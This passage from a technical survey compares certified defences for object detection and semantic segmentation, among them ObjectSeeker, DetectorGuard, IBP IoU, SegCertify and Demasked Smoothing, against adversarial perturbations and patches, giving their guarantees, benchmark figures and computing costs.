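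Without an attack, the original image usually yields a good box for the car. This box covers most of the others, so ObjectSeeker deletes them and reports only that box. If a patch hides the car in the original image, no such box exists, so ObjectSeeker keeps the others and outputs the box it gets by merging them.

An attacker who knows all this could aim at the deletion step. The patch might make the detector report a badly placed box in the original image, just large enough to delete the good one. The certificate has to allow for this. Let b_m be a box from a copy without the patch and b_gt the true box, and write |b| for the area of b. Any box that deletes b_m covers more than τ|b_m| of its area. Some of that may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of b_m that lies outside it. The rest must be on the object. The output therefore contains a box that covers at least this share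 of the object:

> ( τ|b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt| ) / |b_gt|.

The object has a certificate if this value exceeds the threshold T, the minimum share of the object that the guarantee requires. If b_m covers 60% of an object and nothing else, and τ = 0.6, the value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If b_m also covers an area outside the object equal to 20% of the object's size, the value falls to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.28.

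Even for a perfect b_m, the formula gives only 0.6, so with this τ ObjectSeeker cannot guarantee that a box covers more than 60% of an object. This limits its certified recall averaged over all values of T. With 58.9% of VOC objects certified against far-patches at T = 0, the average could be at most about 35%, and it was 34.5%. The formula is also easy to satisfy at T = 0, because b_m can be any size as long as more than 40% of its area lies on the object.

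To certify an object, the program checks that for every permitted patch position, at least one masked copy of the image hides the patch and yields a good enough box. There are many positions, but the check takes little compute because the detector runs only once per mask. The proof uses no random sampling, so it has no chance of error if the attacker stays within the threat model.

Merging can't break the certificate, since a merged box covers at least as much of the object as any of the boxes combined into it. But it can make the box less useful. In a copy where the patch remains visible, an attacker might create a false box that fills the frame, and ObjectSeeker could merge it with the good one.

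### Certified recall against one patch

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with a square patch that covers 1% of the image and T = 0. They also ran DetectorGuard, which may raise an alert instead. Certified recall, in per cent, was as follows:

| Dataset and detector | Defence | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| | DetectorGuard | 31.2 | 23.0 | 10.4 |
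| VOC, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| | DetectorGuard | 11.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| COCO, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Only ObjectSeeker's figures include a guarantee of the right label, so the real gap is a little wider. The detectors were set to find 80% of the objects on clean VOC images and 60% on clean COCO images. The Swin detector's 68.0% is high relative to those levels.

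On driving images from KITTI, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified 48.9% of objects against close-patches and 10.3% against over-patches. Most objects therefore still have no guarantee against a patch placed on them, such as a sticker on a pedestrian or a car. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall stayed almost the same against far- and close-patches, which do not touch the object, but gradually fell against over-patches.

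The version of ObjectSeeker with an IoU guarantee for far-patches separates boxes far from the mask from those near it, and deletes a far box in favor of another box only if their IoU exceeds 0.8. Deletion still reduces accuracy somewhat, so the box from the masked copy needs a minimum IoU with the true box of between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on whether it is too small or too large. On COCO, this version certified 37.8% of objects with YOLOR and 28.6% with Swin.

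### The cost of masking

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, which takes much less computation than median smoothing but is still slow for a vehicle. The runs are independent, so extra GPUs can speed it up. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, one GPU took 771 milliseconds per image and eight took 117. Halving the image width from 1,280 to 640 pixels reduced the eight-GPU time to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. Halving the width again lowered certified recall to 41.2%.

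Certifying against a second patch takes much more computation. One mask may not hide both patches, so Xiang and colleagues blanked out every combination of two masks. Their 40 masks give 820 combinations, and a third patch would bring the number above 10,000. Each extra mask also hides more of the scene, which helps explain the low certified recall against two patches.

### How DetectorGuard proves its alerts

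DetectorGuard leaves the ordinary detector unprotected and adds a second model to check it. Xiang and Mittal built this second model from a classifier in which each internal position receives information from only a 33-by-33-pixel region of the image. The second model maps where objects appear to be. If the map shows a cluster of object positions that none of the detector's boxes covers, DetectorGuard raises an alert.

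The small windows make a proof possible. The positions are eight pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most

> (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8

of them in each direction, or 64 of the map's 2,304 positions. The model also sets all negative evidence for an object to zero, so the worst a patch can do is erase the positive evidence at those 64 positions. The proof erases it for every possible patch location and checks whether a large enough cluster remains on the object. If so, the attacker cannot hide the object without causing an alert.

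In Xiang and Mittal's own tests on VOC, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certified 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5% of objects against far-, close- and over-patches. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no errors on clean images raised these figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%. The weak point is therefore the second model, which has to ignore faint evidence to avoid false alerts and often misses small objects. Against close-patches, DetectorGuard certified about 60% of the dogs in VOC, far more than the average for all classes.

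These figures are lower than those in the table above, although the patch was smaller, at 0.6% of the image. Even the imaginary detector did worse than YOLOR did in the later tests, so a better detector cannot explain the higher figures there. DetectorGuard also raised more false alerts in the later tests, which suggests a more sensitive setting, and a more sensitive map certifies more objects. A certified recall for DetectorGuard therefore means little without its false alert rate.

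Its advantage is speed. It takes almost no longer than the detector alone on two GPUs, and about twice as long on one. Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies more objects only when allowed more than about 20 times the plain detector's computing time.

### Following the bounds through the network

Bound propagation uses the detector's weights, whereas smoothing and masking treat the detector as a black box. The method begins with a range for every pixel value, such as 0.40 to 0.42, and calculates the range of every value in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. Every image in the perturbation set gives an output within the final ranges, so no sampling is necessary.

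The ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two values in one layer both equal the same pixel, which may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but subtracting the two ranges as if they were independent gives −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the result useless. A method called CROWN reduces them by expressing the limits on each output as linear functions of the pixels, so that terms that depend on the same pixel can partly cancel.

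*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to runway detection during aircraft landing. An existing tool calculates a range for each of the four coordinates of the predicted box. The paper's own method, IBP IoU (later called VerifIoU), turns these ranges into a lower bound on IoU.

The simple way is to apply the same range arithmetic to the formula for IoU. For the earlier box of 100 by 100 pixels whose edges may each move 10 pixels, this combines the smallest possible overlap, 6,400 pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 14,400 pixels. The resulting limit is

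> 6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) = 0.36.

No single box has both that overlap and that size. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the worst case always has each coordinate at an end of its range, so checking the same 16 candidate boxes as in median smoothing gives the exact value, 0.64. For the same network, the exact value passes a threshold of 0.5 but the simple one does not.

### Runways in Reykjavík

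The tests used synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport, at 256 by 256 pixels. The detector had three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it output only the four coordinates of a single box. It had no scores, no classes and no NMS. The table gives the percentage of runway boxes certified to keep an IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN for the coordinates. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes are between a tenth of a step and two steps on the 0–255 scale:

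| Permitted change | Size | Simple IoU limit | Exact IoU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value separately | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness of the whole image | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| | 0.006 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |

The brightness changes are ten times as large, but they are easier to certify because only one number varies. When the tool used plain ranges instead of CROWN for the coordinates, it certified no boxes.

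The percentages for separate changes correspond to only 36 images, so 97.2% means 35 of them. Most failures occurred when the aircraft was far from the runway, which then covered as few as 70 pixels. If the runway's bounding box measures 7 by 10 pixels, each edge can move by little more than one pixel before the IoU falls to 0.5.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also looked at the rest of the landing system, where a second network finds the corners of the runway inside the box. Other researchers had already verified a network for that task. The detector was certifiably stable on every tested image for changes of up to 0.0002 per value, but the second network was certifiably stable only for changes of up to 0.00000001. If an error in either stage can cause a bad landing, the guarantee for the whole system can be no better than the weaker of the two.

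### A small YOLO as a test case

YOLO detectors are much harder to verify because they predict many boxes at once. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that is a step toward verifying them. It uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and an input of 52 by 52 pixels, which has 64 times fewer values than a 416 by 416 image. The network still predicts 845 boxes, five for each of 169 grid cells.

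The verifier must prove that, under every permitted change, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a threshold. The property applies to the raw boxes, before NMS. The benchmark's description includes no minimum IoU and no limit on false boxes. A hiding attack succeeds only if it suppresses all the correct boxes at once.

A proof that one particular box always survives would be enough, but there may be no such box, because one might survive when the image gets darker and another when it gets brighter. In such cases, the leading verifiers divide the set of changes into smaller parts until they can prove the property for each part or find a counterexample. The number of parts can grow very quickly, and the competition allows at most six hours for all the cases in a benchmark.

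The competition ranked seven tools, but only the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams list the YOLO benchmark among those they entered. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed it. The benchmark was in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams had voted to include in the regular track.

The competition also guards against faulty proofs. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that claims to prove one of them probably has a bug. Bound propagation leaves no statistical chance of error, but a bug in the software can still produce an invalid certificate.

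### The position in 2026

Recent work does not claim to have surpassed these methods on large detectors. Lébé and colleagues, whose LipSSD has no certificate, wrote in July 2026 that formal verification did not yet apply to large detection models and datasets. They find median smoothing attractive because it covers both coordinates and classes, but consider it hard to use where detection has to be fast. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), which certifies an object's position and orientation from an image, also describes existing proofs for detectors as limited to small changes around a given image. COMMIT's certificates for rotation and distance are an exception, but they cover only one parameter at a time.

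Since 2020, the largest gain on standard photographs has come from changing the threat model. ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects on COCO than median smoothing does because a patch leaves most of the image unchanged, and a proof can be based on the unchanged part. Nothing comparable is available against an attacker who may change every pixel.

### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The three approaches have headline results of 4.2%, 68.0% and 97.2%, but these numbers measure different things:

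| | Median smoothing | ObjectSeeker | IBP IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | ℓ2 distance up to 0.36 | One patch, 1% of the image, any content | Each value by up to 0.0004 |
| Promise | IoU above 0.5, right label, limited number of boxes | A box with the right label on some part of the object | IoU of at least 0.5 for a single box |
| Detector | Any | Any | Small network with one box |
| Test images | COCO | VOC | Synthetic runways |
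| Headline result | 4.2% certified AP | 68.0% certified recall, far-patch | 97.2% of boxes |
| Chance of error | Small | None | None if the software is correct |
| Detector runs per image | 2,000 | 121 | One calculation of bounds |

The highest percentage was obtained with the smallest perturbation set. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Changing each by 0.0004 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.18, and changing each by 0.0008 gives 0.355. Every change to separate pixel values in the runway table therefore lies inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.36, the limit for median smoothing. IBP IoU certifies more boxes largely because its task is simpler, its network is smaller and the attacker is weaker.

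The patch set and the ℓ2 ball can't be ordered in this way, because neither contains the other. Turning a 42-by-42 patch of black pixels white is an ℓ2 change of 73, about 200 times the limit for median smoothing. But even a tiny change to two opposite corners of the image is outside the set of single patches.

Similar results on the same dataset can represent different guarantees. On COCO, median smoothing reached a certified recall of about 15%, and ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified 15.5% of objects against patches placed on the object (over-patches). The median smoothing result requires an IoU above 0.5 under an imperceptible perturbation, while the ObjectSeeker result requires only some overlap with the object. The detectors also differed, and ObjectSeeker's was set to find many more objects on clean images.

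Methods can be meaningfully ranked only when they share the same perturbation set, guarantee and test images, as ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard nearly do in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. Otherwise, the choice of method depends on the expected attack. For example, an ℓ2 certificate is no use against a poster beside the road, however high its percentage. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect more than the proof provides. A buyer comparing 97.2% with 4.2% could easily expect too much.

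Some guarantees for detectors don't concern attackers. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use labelled images to choose how many boxes to keep and how much to enlarge them, so that the average error on new images stays below a chosen level. The method works with any detector and doesn't require a small network or repeatedly adding noise. But the new images must come from the same source as the labelled ones. An attacker who picks one image and alters it breaks this condition, and a bound on the average error doesn't limit the error on that image.

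## What to guarantee for segmentation and how it is certified

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it assigns about 2.1 million labels to a 2048 by 1024 image from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes. Some of these labels, often at the edges of objects, are so unstable that a guarantee covering every label would almost always fail.

Perturbations too small to see can still make segmentation less accurate. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Arnab, Miksik and Torr attacked a range of models with ℓ∞ limits from 0.25 to 32 steps out of 255. At 0.25, rounding the image to whole steps would usually remove the perturbation, yet every model lost at least 9% of its IoU under each attack. On the Cityscapes images, shrunk to 1024 by 512 pixels, such a perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.2, which is larger than most of the certified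 radii below.

### What could stay fixed

A guarantee can promise less than a perfectly stable label map in several ways:

| Target | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | These particular pixels keep their labels | Overstates what a single attack can do |
| Number of pixels | At least this many labels hold at once | The lost ones may all belong to one pedestrian |
| Worst-case IoU | The overlap for each class stays above a minimum | Very hard to prove for rare classes |
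| One class or region | At most this share of its pixels goes missing | Allows false pixels elsewhere |
| Coarser labels | A vehicle stays a vehicle | A car may become a truck |

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of guarantee for any of these measures. The first bounds the worst result that an attack of a given size could cause, and the second bounds the size of the attack needed to cause a given bad result, such as half of the labels being wrong.

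A high pixel count can hide the loss of small objects, as with the pedestrian at dusk. In a Cityscapes image, 0.1% of the labels could cover five pedestrians of that size.

IoU does not have this fault, but it also falls when pixels outside an object are given its class. Suppose pedestrians cover 1% of an image and all their pixels have certificates, while another 10% of the image has none. If an attacker could change the predicted label of that 10% to "pedestrian", the pedestrian IoU would fall from 100% to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A useful bound on mIoU therefore needs certificates for nearly all of the background too.

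### SegCertify

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) explains why the two obvious ways to extend randomized smoothing to segmentation fail. The first treats the whole label map as a single class. But even if each pixel independently had its usual label in 99.9999% of the noisy copies, only about 12% of the copies of a Cityscapes image would have the usual map. The second certifies each pixel and reports the smallest radius, so one bad pixel determines the result for the whole image.

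Their own method, SegCertify, leaves the unstable pixels out:

1. Run the model on 10 noisy copies of the image and note each pixel's most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100 new copies and count how often each pixel gets that label. Reusing the first 10 would bias the count in favour of the guess.
3. For each pixel, test whether the label's true share among noisy copies exceeds a threshold τ, such as 75%.
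4. Keep the label if the test succeeds after a correction for the number of tests. Otherwise, abstain on that pixel.

All the labels that remain have the same certified radius, given by the formula for classifiers with τ in place of p:

> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

An attacker with this ℓ2 limit can change one colour value by 43 steps out of 255, or every value in a Cityscapes image by about a sixtieth of a step.

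Without the correction, testing 2.1 million pixels with a 0.1% chance of error each could produce about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify limits the chance of even one false certificate in the image to 0.1%. The simplest way to do this, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 0.1% by the number of tests, so a pixel passes only if at least 98 of its 100 copies agree. SegCertify instead uses Holm's correction, which starts with the clearest cases and relaxes the requirement as more pixels pass. Once about 77% of pixels have passed, 97 agreeing copies are enough.

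Both corrections require far more agreement than the nominal 75%, and only more copies would bring the requirement closer to that figure. At τ = 0.95, 100 copies can't certify any pixel even if they all agree, so Fischer and colleagues used 500.

Their theorem states that the output for a certified pixel cannot change at all, which is slightly too strong. As with smoothed classifiers, an attack inside the radius can still cause an abstention, for example by lowering the label's share from 80% to 60%, below the 75% threshold. Ruling out abstentions would require a share of about 91% before the attack, and more when the test uses only 100 copies.

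Fischer and colleagues tested the method on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes. The table gives the percentage of pixels with the right label and the percentage on which the model abstained:

| Model | Radius | Cityscapes: right | Abstained | Pascal Context: right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
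| Trained on noise, no smoothing | None | 91 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 11 | 55 | 22 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 78 | 20 | 46 | 34 |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34 | 40 | 17 | 41 |
| Same, image sides halved | 0.34 | 86 | 10 | 36 | 21 |
| σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95, sides quartered | 0.82 | 77 | 20 | 10 | 61 |

At a radius of 0.17, pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is only nine points below the ordinary model's, but mIoU falls from 81% to 59%, so performance drops more on the rarer classes. Certification takes about 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for the ordinary model.

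Shrinking the image before segmentation helps because it averages every four neighbouring pixels into one. This cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.25, the level at which Fischer and colleagues trained the model.

*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) instead removes the noise with a diffusion model, so the segmentation model can train on clean images. Compared with SegCertify on full-size Cityscapes images, this raised accuracy from 6% to 47% at a radius of 0.67 and from 34% to 65% at 0.34, but lowered it from 88% to 77% at 0.17. However, Fischer and colleagues had already reached 86% at 0.34 and 77% at 0.82 with SegCertify by shrinking the images.

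The diffusion model looks more useful on Pascal Context. At a radius of 0.34, it reached 54% with a newer segmentation network and 42% with the type of network SegCertify used. SegCertify itself reached 36% on half-size images.

An attacker can also use certified radii. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) estimates a radius for every pixel and concentrates the attack on the pixels where it is small. On Pascal VOC, with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 10, pixel accuracy under attack was 22% with SegCertify and 41% with FastADT, an uncertified defence, compared with 95% on clean images. These results do not contradict the certificates, since the limit is more than ten times the largest radius in the table if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

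### Coarser labels instead of abstention

Abstentions are most common where objects meet. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) reports that on Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19% of boundary pixels and 5% of the others. The paper also reports that an unstable pixel often switches between related classes. If 55 of 100 noisy copies label a pixel "car" and 43 label it "truck", neither label can pass the test, but "vehicle" can because it covers 98 of the copies.

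The method arranges the classes in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "truck", and "dynamic obstacle" above "vehicle". It uses the first few noisy copies to decide how coarse each pixel's label should be. The closer the two leading classes are, the higher up the tree the label goes. It then counts labels at that level on new copies and continues as SegCertify does, with the same radius.

A model could get a perfect score by giving every pixel the broadest label, so Anani and colleagues weight each correct label by how specific it is. If a label covers G of the K original classes, it earns

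> 1 − log G / log K.

With Cityscapes' 19 classes, an exact label earns 1 and a label that covers four classes earns 0.53. At a radius of 0.17, the results on 100 images from each dataset were:

| Dataset | Abstained: SegCertify | Abstained: coarser labels | Score: SegCertify | Score: coarser labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
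| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The gain in information is small, but the change adds almost no overhead and helps most on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes. When a car has to brake, the label "vehicle" is as useful as "truck". The method can do little for a pixel that switches between "pedestrian" and "road", because any label that covers both is too broad to be useful.

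### One attack has to fool every pixel

SegCertify tests each pixel against its own worst attack and counts the survivors. A real attacker must choose one altered image for all of them. In symbols, with each bracket worth 1 if the pixel keeps its label and 0 if not,

> min over x′ of Σₙ [pixel n keeps its label] ≥ Σₙ min over x′ of [pixel n keeps its label].

The left side is the number of labels that survive the worst single attack. On the right side, the attacker can use a different image for each pixel, so the number can be much smaller.

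Take two pixels, one whose label depends only on the left half of the image and one whose label depends only on the right half. Each label withstands any change to its own half with an ℓ2 length below 0.3. An attacker with a limit of 0.4 can break either label by spending everything on one half, so neither pixel has a certificate of its own. Breaking both takes a change of length

> √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42,

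which exceeds the limit. At least one label therefore always survives, although nobody can tell in advance which. The advantage grows with the number of regions. If an image had 100 such regions and the limit were 1, the attacker could break at most 11 of them, while separate certificates would cover none.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues were the first to prove guarantees of this kind, in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first published in 2021). They tested the guarantees on graphs, where a network labels each node using information from its neighbours. On the Citeseer dataset, the average number of altered features that the certificate tolerated rose from 7 to 351. The proof needs each label to depend on a small, known part of the input. Fischer and colleagues object that modern segmentation models commonly use information from the whole image. The attacks that remove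 objects from one half of an image by changing the other half support this objection.

Ordinary smoothing can't supply the missing information about where each label is sensitive. It adds the same noise everywhere, so its certificates limit only the total size of the change, and every change of a given size threatens the same pixels. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, therefore vary the noise. They divide the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, they add little noise there and more noise to distant cells. If the label's share among the noisy copies is p, it withstands every change for which

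> Σ over cells ( length of the change in the cell / noise in the cell )² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

If p = 0.9 and the noise is 0.15 in the pixel's own cell and 1.0 in the farthest cell, the label withstands a change of 0.19 in the pixel's own cell or 1.28 in the farthest. A linear program then divides the attacker's budget among the cells in the most damaging way and gives a lower bound on the number of labels that stay the same.

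On Pascal VOC, with noise between these two levels, separate certificates covered no pixels beyond an ℓ2 distance of 0.45. Combining the same certificates in the linear program extended that distance to 1.15. In another test, the method had an mIoU about six points higher than SegCertify's and a slightly larger average radius.

However, a three-by-five grid needs 15 separate sets of noisy copies, 153,600 copies in total. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same number of copies, it did better over most of the range. Massena and colleagues report that the method takes 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes.

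### Certificates without sampling

Massena and colleagues avoid noisy copies by building the whole segmentation network from layers that cannot amplify a change, the principle that LipSSD applied to part of a detector. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify the ℓ2 length of a change. If the two highest class scores for a pixel differ by m, changing its label takes an attack of length at least

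> r = m / (√2 · L).

An attack can change the scores of all the pixels together by at most L times its length. Therefore, as in the two-region example, the sum of r² over the broken pixels cannot exceed ε². To find the most pixels that an attack could break, the program sorts the pixels by r, smallest first, and adds up r² until the total reaches ε².

Suppose each of the million or so pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image has an r of 0.001. An attack of length 0.1 is 100 times r, so no pixel can be certified on its own. But the attack can break at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 pixels at once, or about 1% of the image.

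Massena and colleagues compared this with SegCertify on Cityscapes and counted abstentions as errors:

| ℓ2 limit | Method | Model runs | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
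| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

SegCertify is more accurate if it has enough noisy copies of the image, but the Lipschitz network is about 600 times as fast, and its time of a tenth of a second is short enough for some live video. SegCertify also identifies which pixels are certified, while the Lipschitz guarantee gives only their number. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) sets out how each method formulates its guarantee before comparing methods on Cityscapes, because the formulations differ slightly.

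Constraining the layers lowers accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained their constrained network purely for accuracy, it reached an mIoU of 51.8% on clean Cityscapes images, compared with 64.6% for the same design without the constraint. With this training, the constrained network's labels were too fragile for useful certificates, so for the table they used training that sacrifices more accuracy for robustness.

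They also certified the worst-case IoU of a single class, which has to account for both missing and false pixels. The program tries each way of splitting the budget between erasing true pixels of the class and adding false ones, and keeps the lowest IoU. For people in Cityscapes, the results were:

| ℓ2 limit | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
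| 0.1 | 3.8% |

A limit of 0.01 allows a change of less than three steps to a single colour value. At 0.1, where the certified pixel accuracy in the comparison with SegCertify was 81.8%, there is practically no guarantee for segmenting people. This is partly because the proof allows any change to the scores whose total size is within the bound, even if no image could produce it. In tests on photographs of pets, actual attacks did less damage than the certificates allowed, and the gap widened as the limit grew. The true IoU under attack may therefore be much higher than the 3.8% that the certificate guarantees.

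For some uses, missed pixels are the most important errors. On images from inside the bowel, the certificate guaranteed only that an attack of length 0.1 would hide no more than 61% of a polyp's pixels, and one of length 0.3 no more than 87%. The same study gives 0.42 as the average attack length needed to hide 70%. This is compatible with the 87% figure because both are averages over images, and a few very robust images can raise the average attack length while the others remain easy to break. A guarantee stated as an average budget therefore doesn't ensure protection for any particular patient.

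These measures need true labels, which are not available in live use. Massena and colleagues therefore certify stability for that setting, meaning the share of labels that would stay the same, whether or not they are correct. Because ℓ2 distance is the same in both directions, a certificate for a received image also covers the clean original if the attacker stayed within the limit. The same argument does not work for patches, which is why MRCert needed extra work for classifiers.

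### Patches on a segmented scene

Masking protects a detector because some copies of the image hide the patch. In segmentation, the model must also label the pixels behind the mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem with inpainting, in which a second network fills the hidden areas with plausible content. An ordinary segmentation model, with no special training, then labels the completed image.

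Demasked Smoothing can give two guarantees for a pixel. Recovery means that the pixel keeps its label under any permitted patch. Detection means that the pixel either keeps its label or triggers an alert.

For recovery, the method cuts the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch and makes five masked copies. The first copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, up to the fifth. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two of the five copies. Each pixel gets the majority label across the copies. If all five labels for a pixel match on the clean image, at least three still match after the attack, so the majority label cannot change.

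For attack detection, each copy hides only one strip, and the strips overlap enough that one of them covers the patch wherever it is. The model outputs its ordinary segmentation and raises an alert for every pixel where the label from any copy differs from that output. Suppose that, for the clean image, the labels from all the copies match the output at a pixel. The copy that hides the patch is identical before and after the attack, so its label stays the same. If the attacker changes the output at that pixel, it no longer matches this label, and the model raises an alert.

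Both proofs work for any inpainting network, good or bad, and involve no chance of error. The quality of the inpainting affects only how many pixels get certificates. In the following results, "certified" means both certified and correct. The last column is the certified share of each class's pixels, averaged over classes:

| Guarantee and patch size | Dataset | mIoU, clean images | Certified pixels | Certified recall by class |
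|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% | ADE20K | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Detection, 1% | COCO-Stuff | 37.8% | 47.1% | 26.8% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | ADE20K | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | COCO-Stuff | 21.9% | 29.5% | 11.1% |

Detection leaves the ordinary output unchanged, so its mIoU is the same as the undefended model's. But it also raises false alerts, which covered about 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

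Recovery gives a usable label without alerts but more than halves mIoU on ADE20K, which has varied scenes and 150 classes. Small objects probably account for much of the loss. In a 1000 by 600 image, a square patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 55 pixels wide, and so are the columns. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide usually fits inside one column and is visible in only one copy. In the other four, the inpainting network is likely to fill the gap with road, and the vote then removes the pedestrian from the segmentation even when nobody has attacked the image.

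Large classes such as road, sky and buildings do much better. For classes that cover more than a fifth of the images in which they appear, certified recall on ADE20K was 57% for detection and 41% for recovery. Columns worked better than rows, which certified only 32% of pixels for recovery. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that this is because a vertical strip crosses the horizon and so shows a little of most of the background.

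They report recall because their certificates give no useful bound on false pixels and therefore none on mIoU. Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K test images on five GPUs took 1.2 hours for recovery and two hours for detection, or about two to four seconds per image.

### Models that take a prompt

Segment Anything (SAM) and its successors have no fixed list of classes. The user supplies a prompt, such as a click, a box or, for SAM3, a phrase, and the model returns a mask of the matching pixels. Its output F(x, q) depends on both the image x and the prompt q, so a threat model also needs a set Q(q) of prompts that should give the same answer. The general guarantee becomes

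> for every x′ in A(x) and every q′ in Q(q), property P holds of F(x′, q′).

Recent attacks change only the image, and the user chooses the prompt. *Robust SAM* (2025) limits the change to each pixel value and targets internal features that matter for both clicks and boxes, so that the attack works with either using one altered image. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) misleads SAM3 under click, box and text prompts. A guarantee for every pair of image and prompt covers both attackers who know the prompt and weaker attackers who must alter the image before seeing it.

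Prompts vary even without an attacker. *BREPS* (2026) warns that a model can have a high average IoU with one standard box per object and still give very different masks for other boxes that a user might just as reasonably draw. Q should therefore include this normal imprecision. The set of allowed boxes is finite, so a program could check every box for a given image. If each edge may move up to five pixels either way, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 boxes. To certify against pixel changes as well, using 100 noisy copies of the image, the program would have to check about 1.5 million combinations.

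Whether the attacker may choose the prompt depends on where the prompt comes from. An attacker normally cannot change a user's click, but if a detector supplies the box, an attacker who alters the image can also shift the box. A certificate for the detector would then help define Q. If it guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, Q must contain every box that meets this condition, which is a much larger set than one covering only a user's small errors. An attacker who can write any prompt could request a different object, so no guarantee about the original object would make sense.

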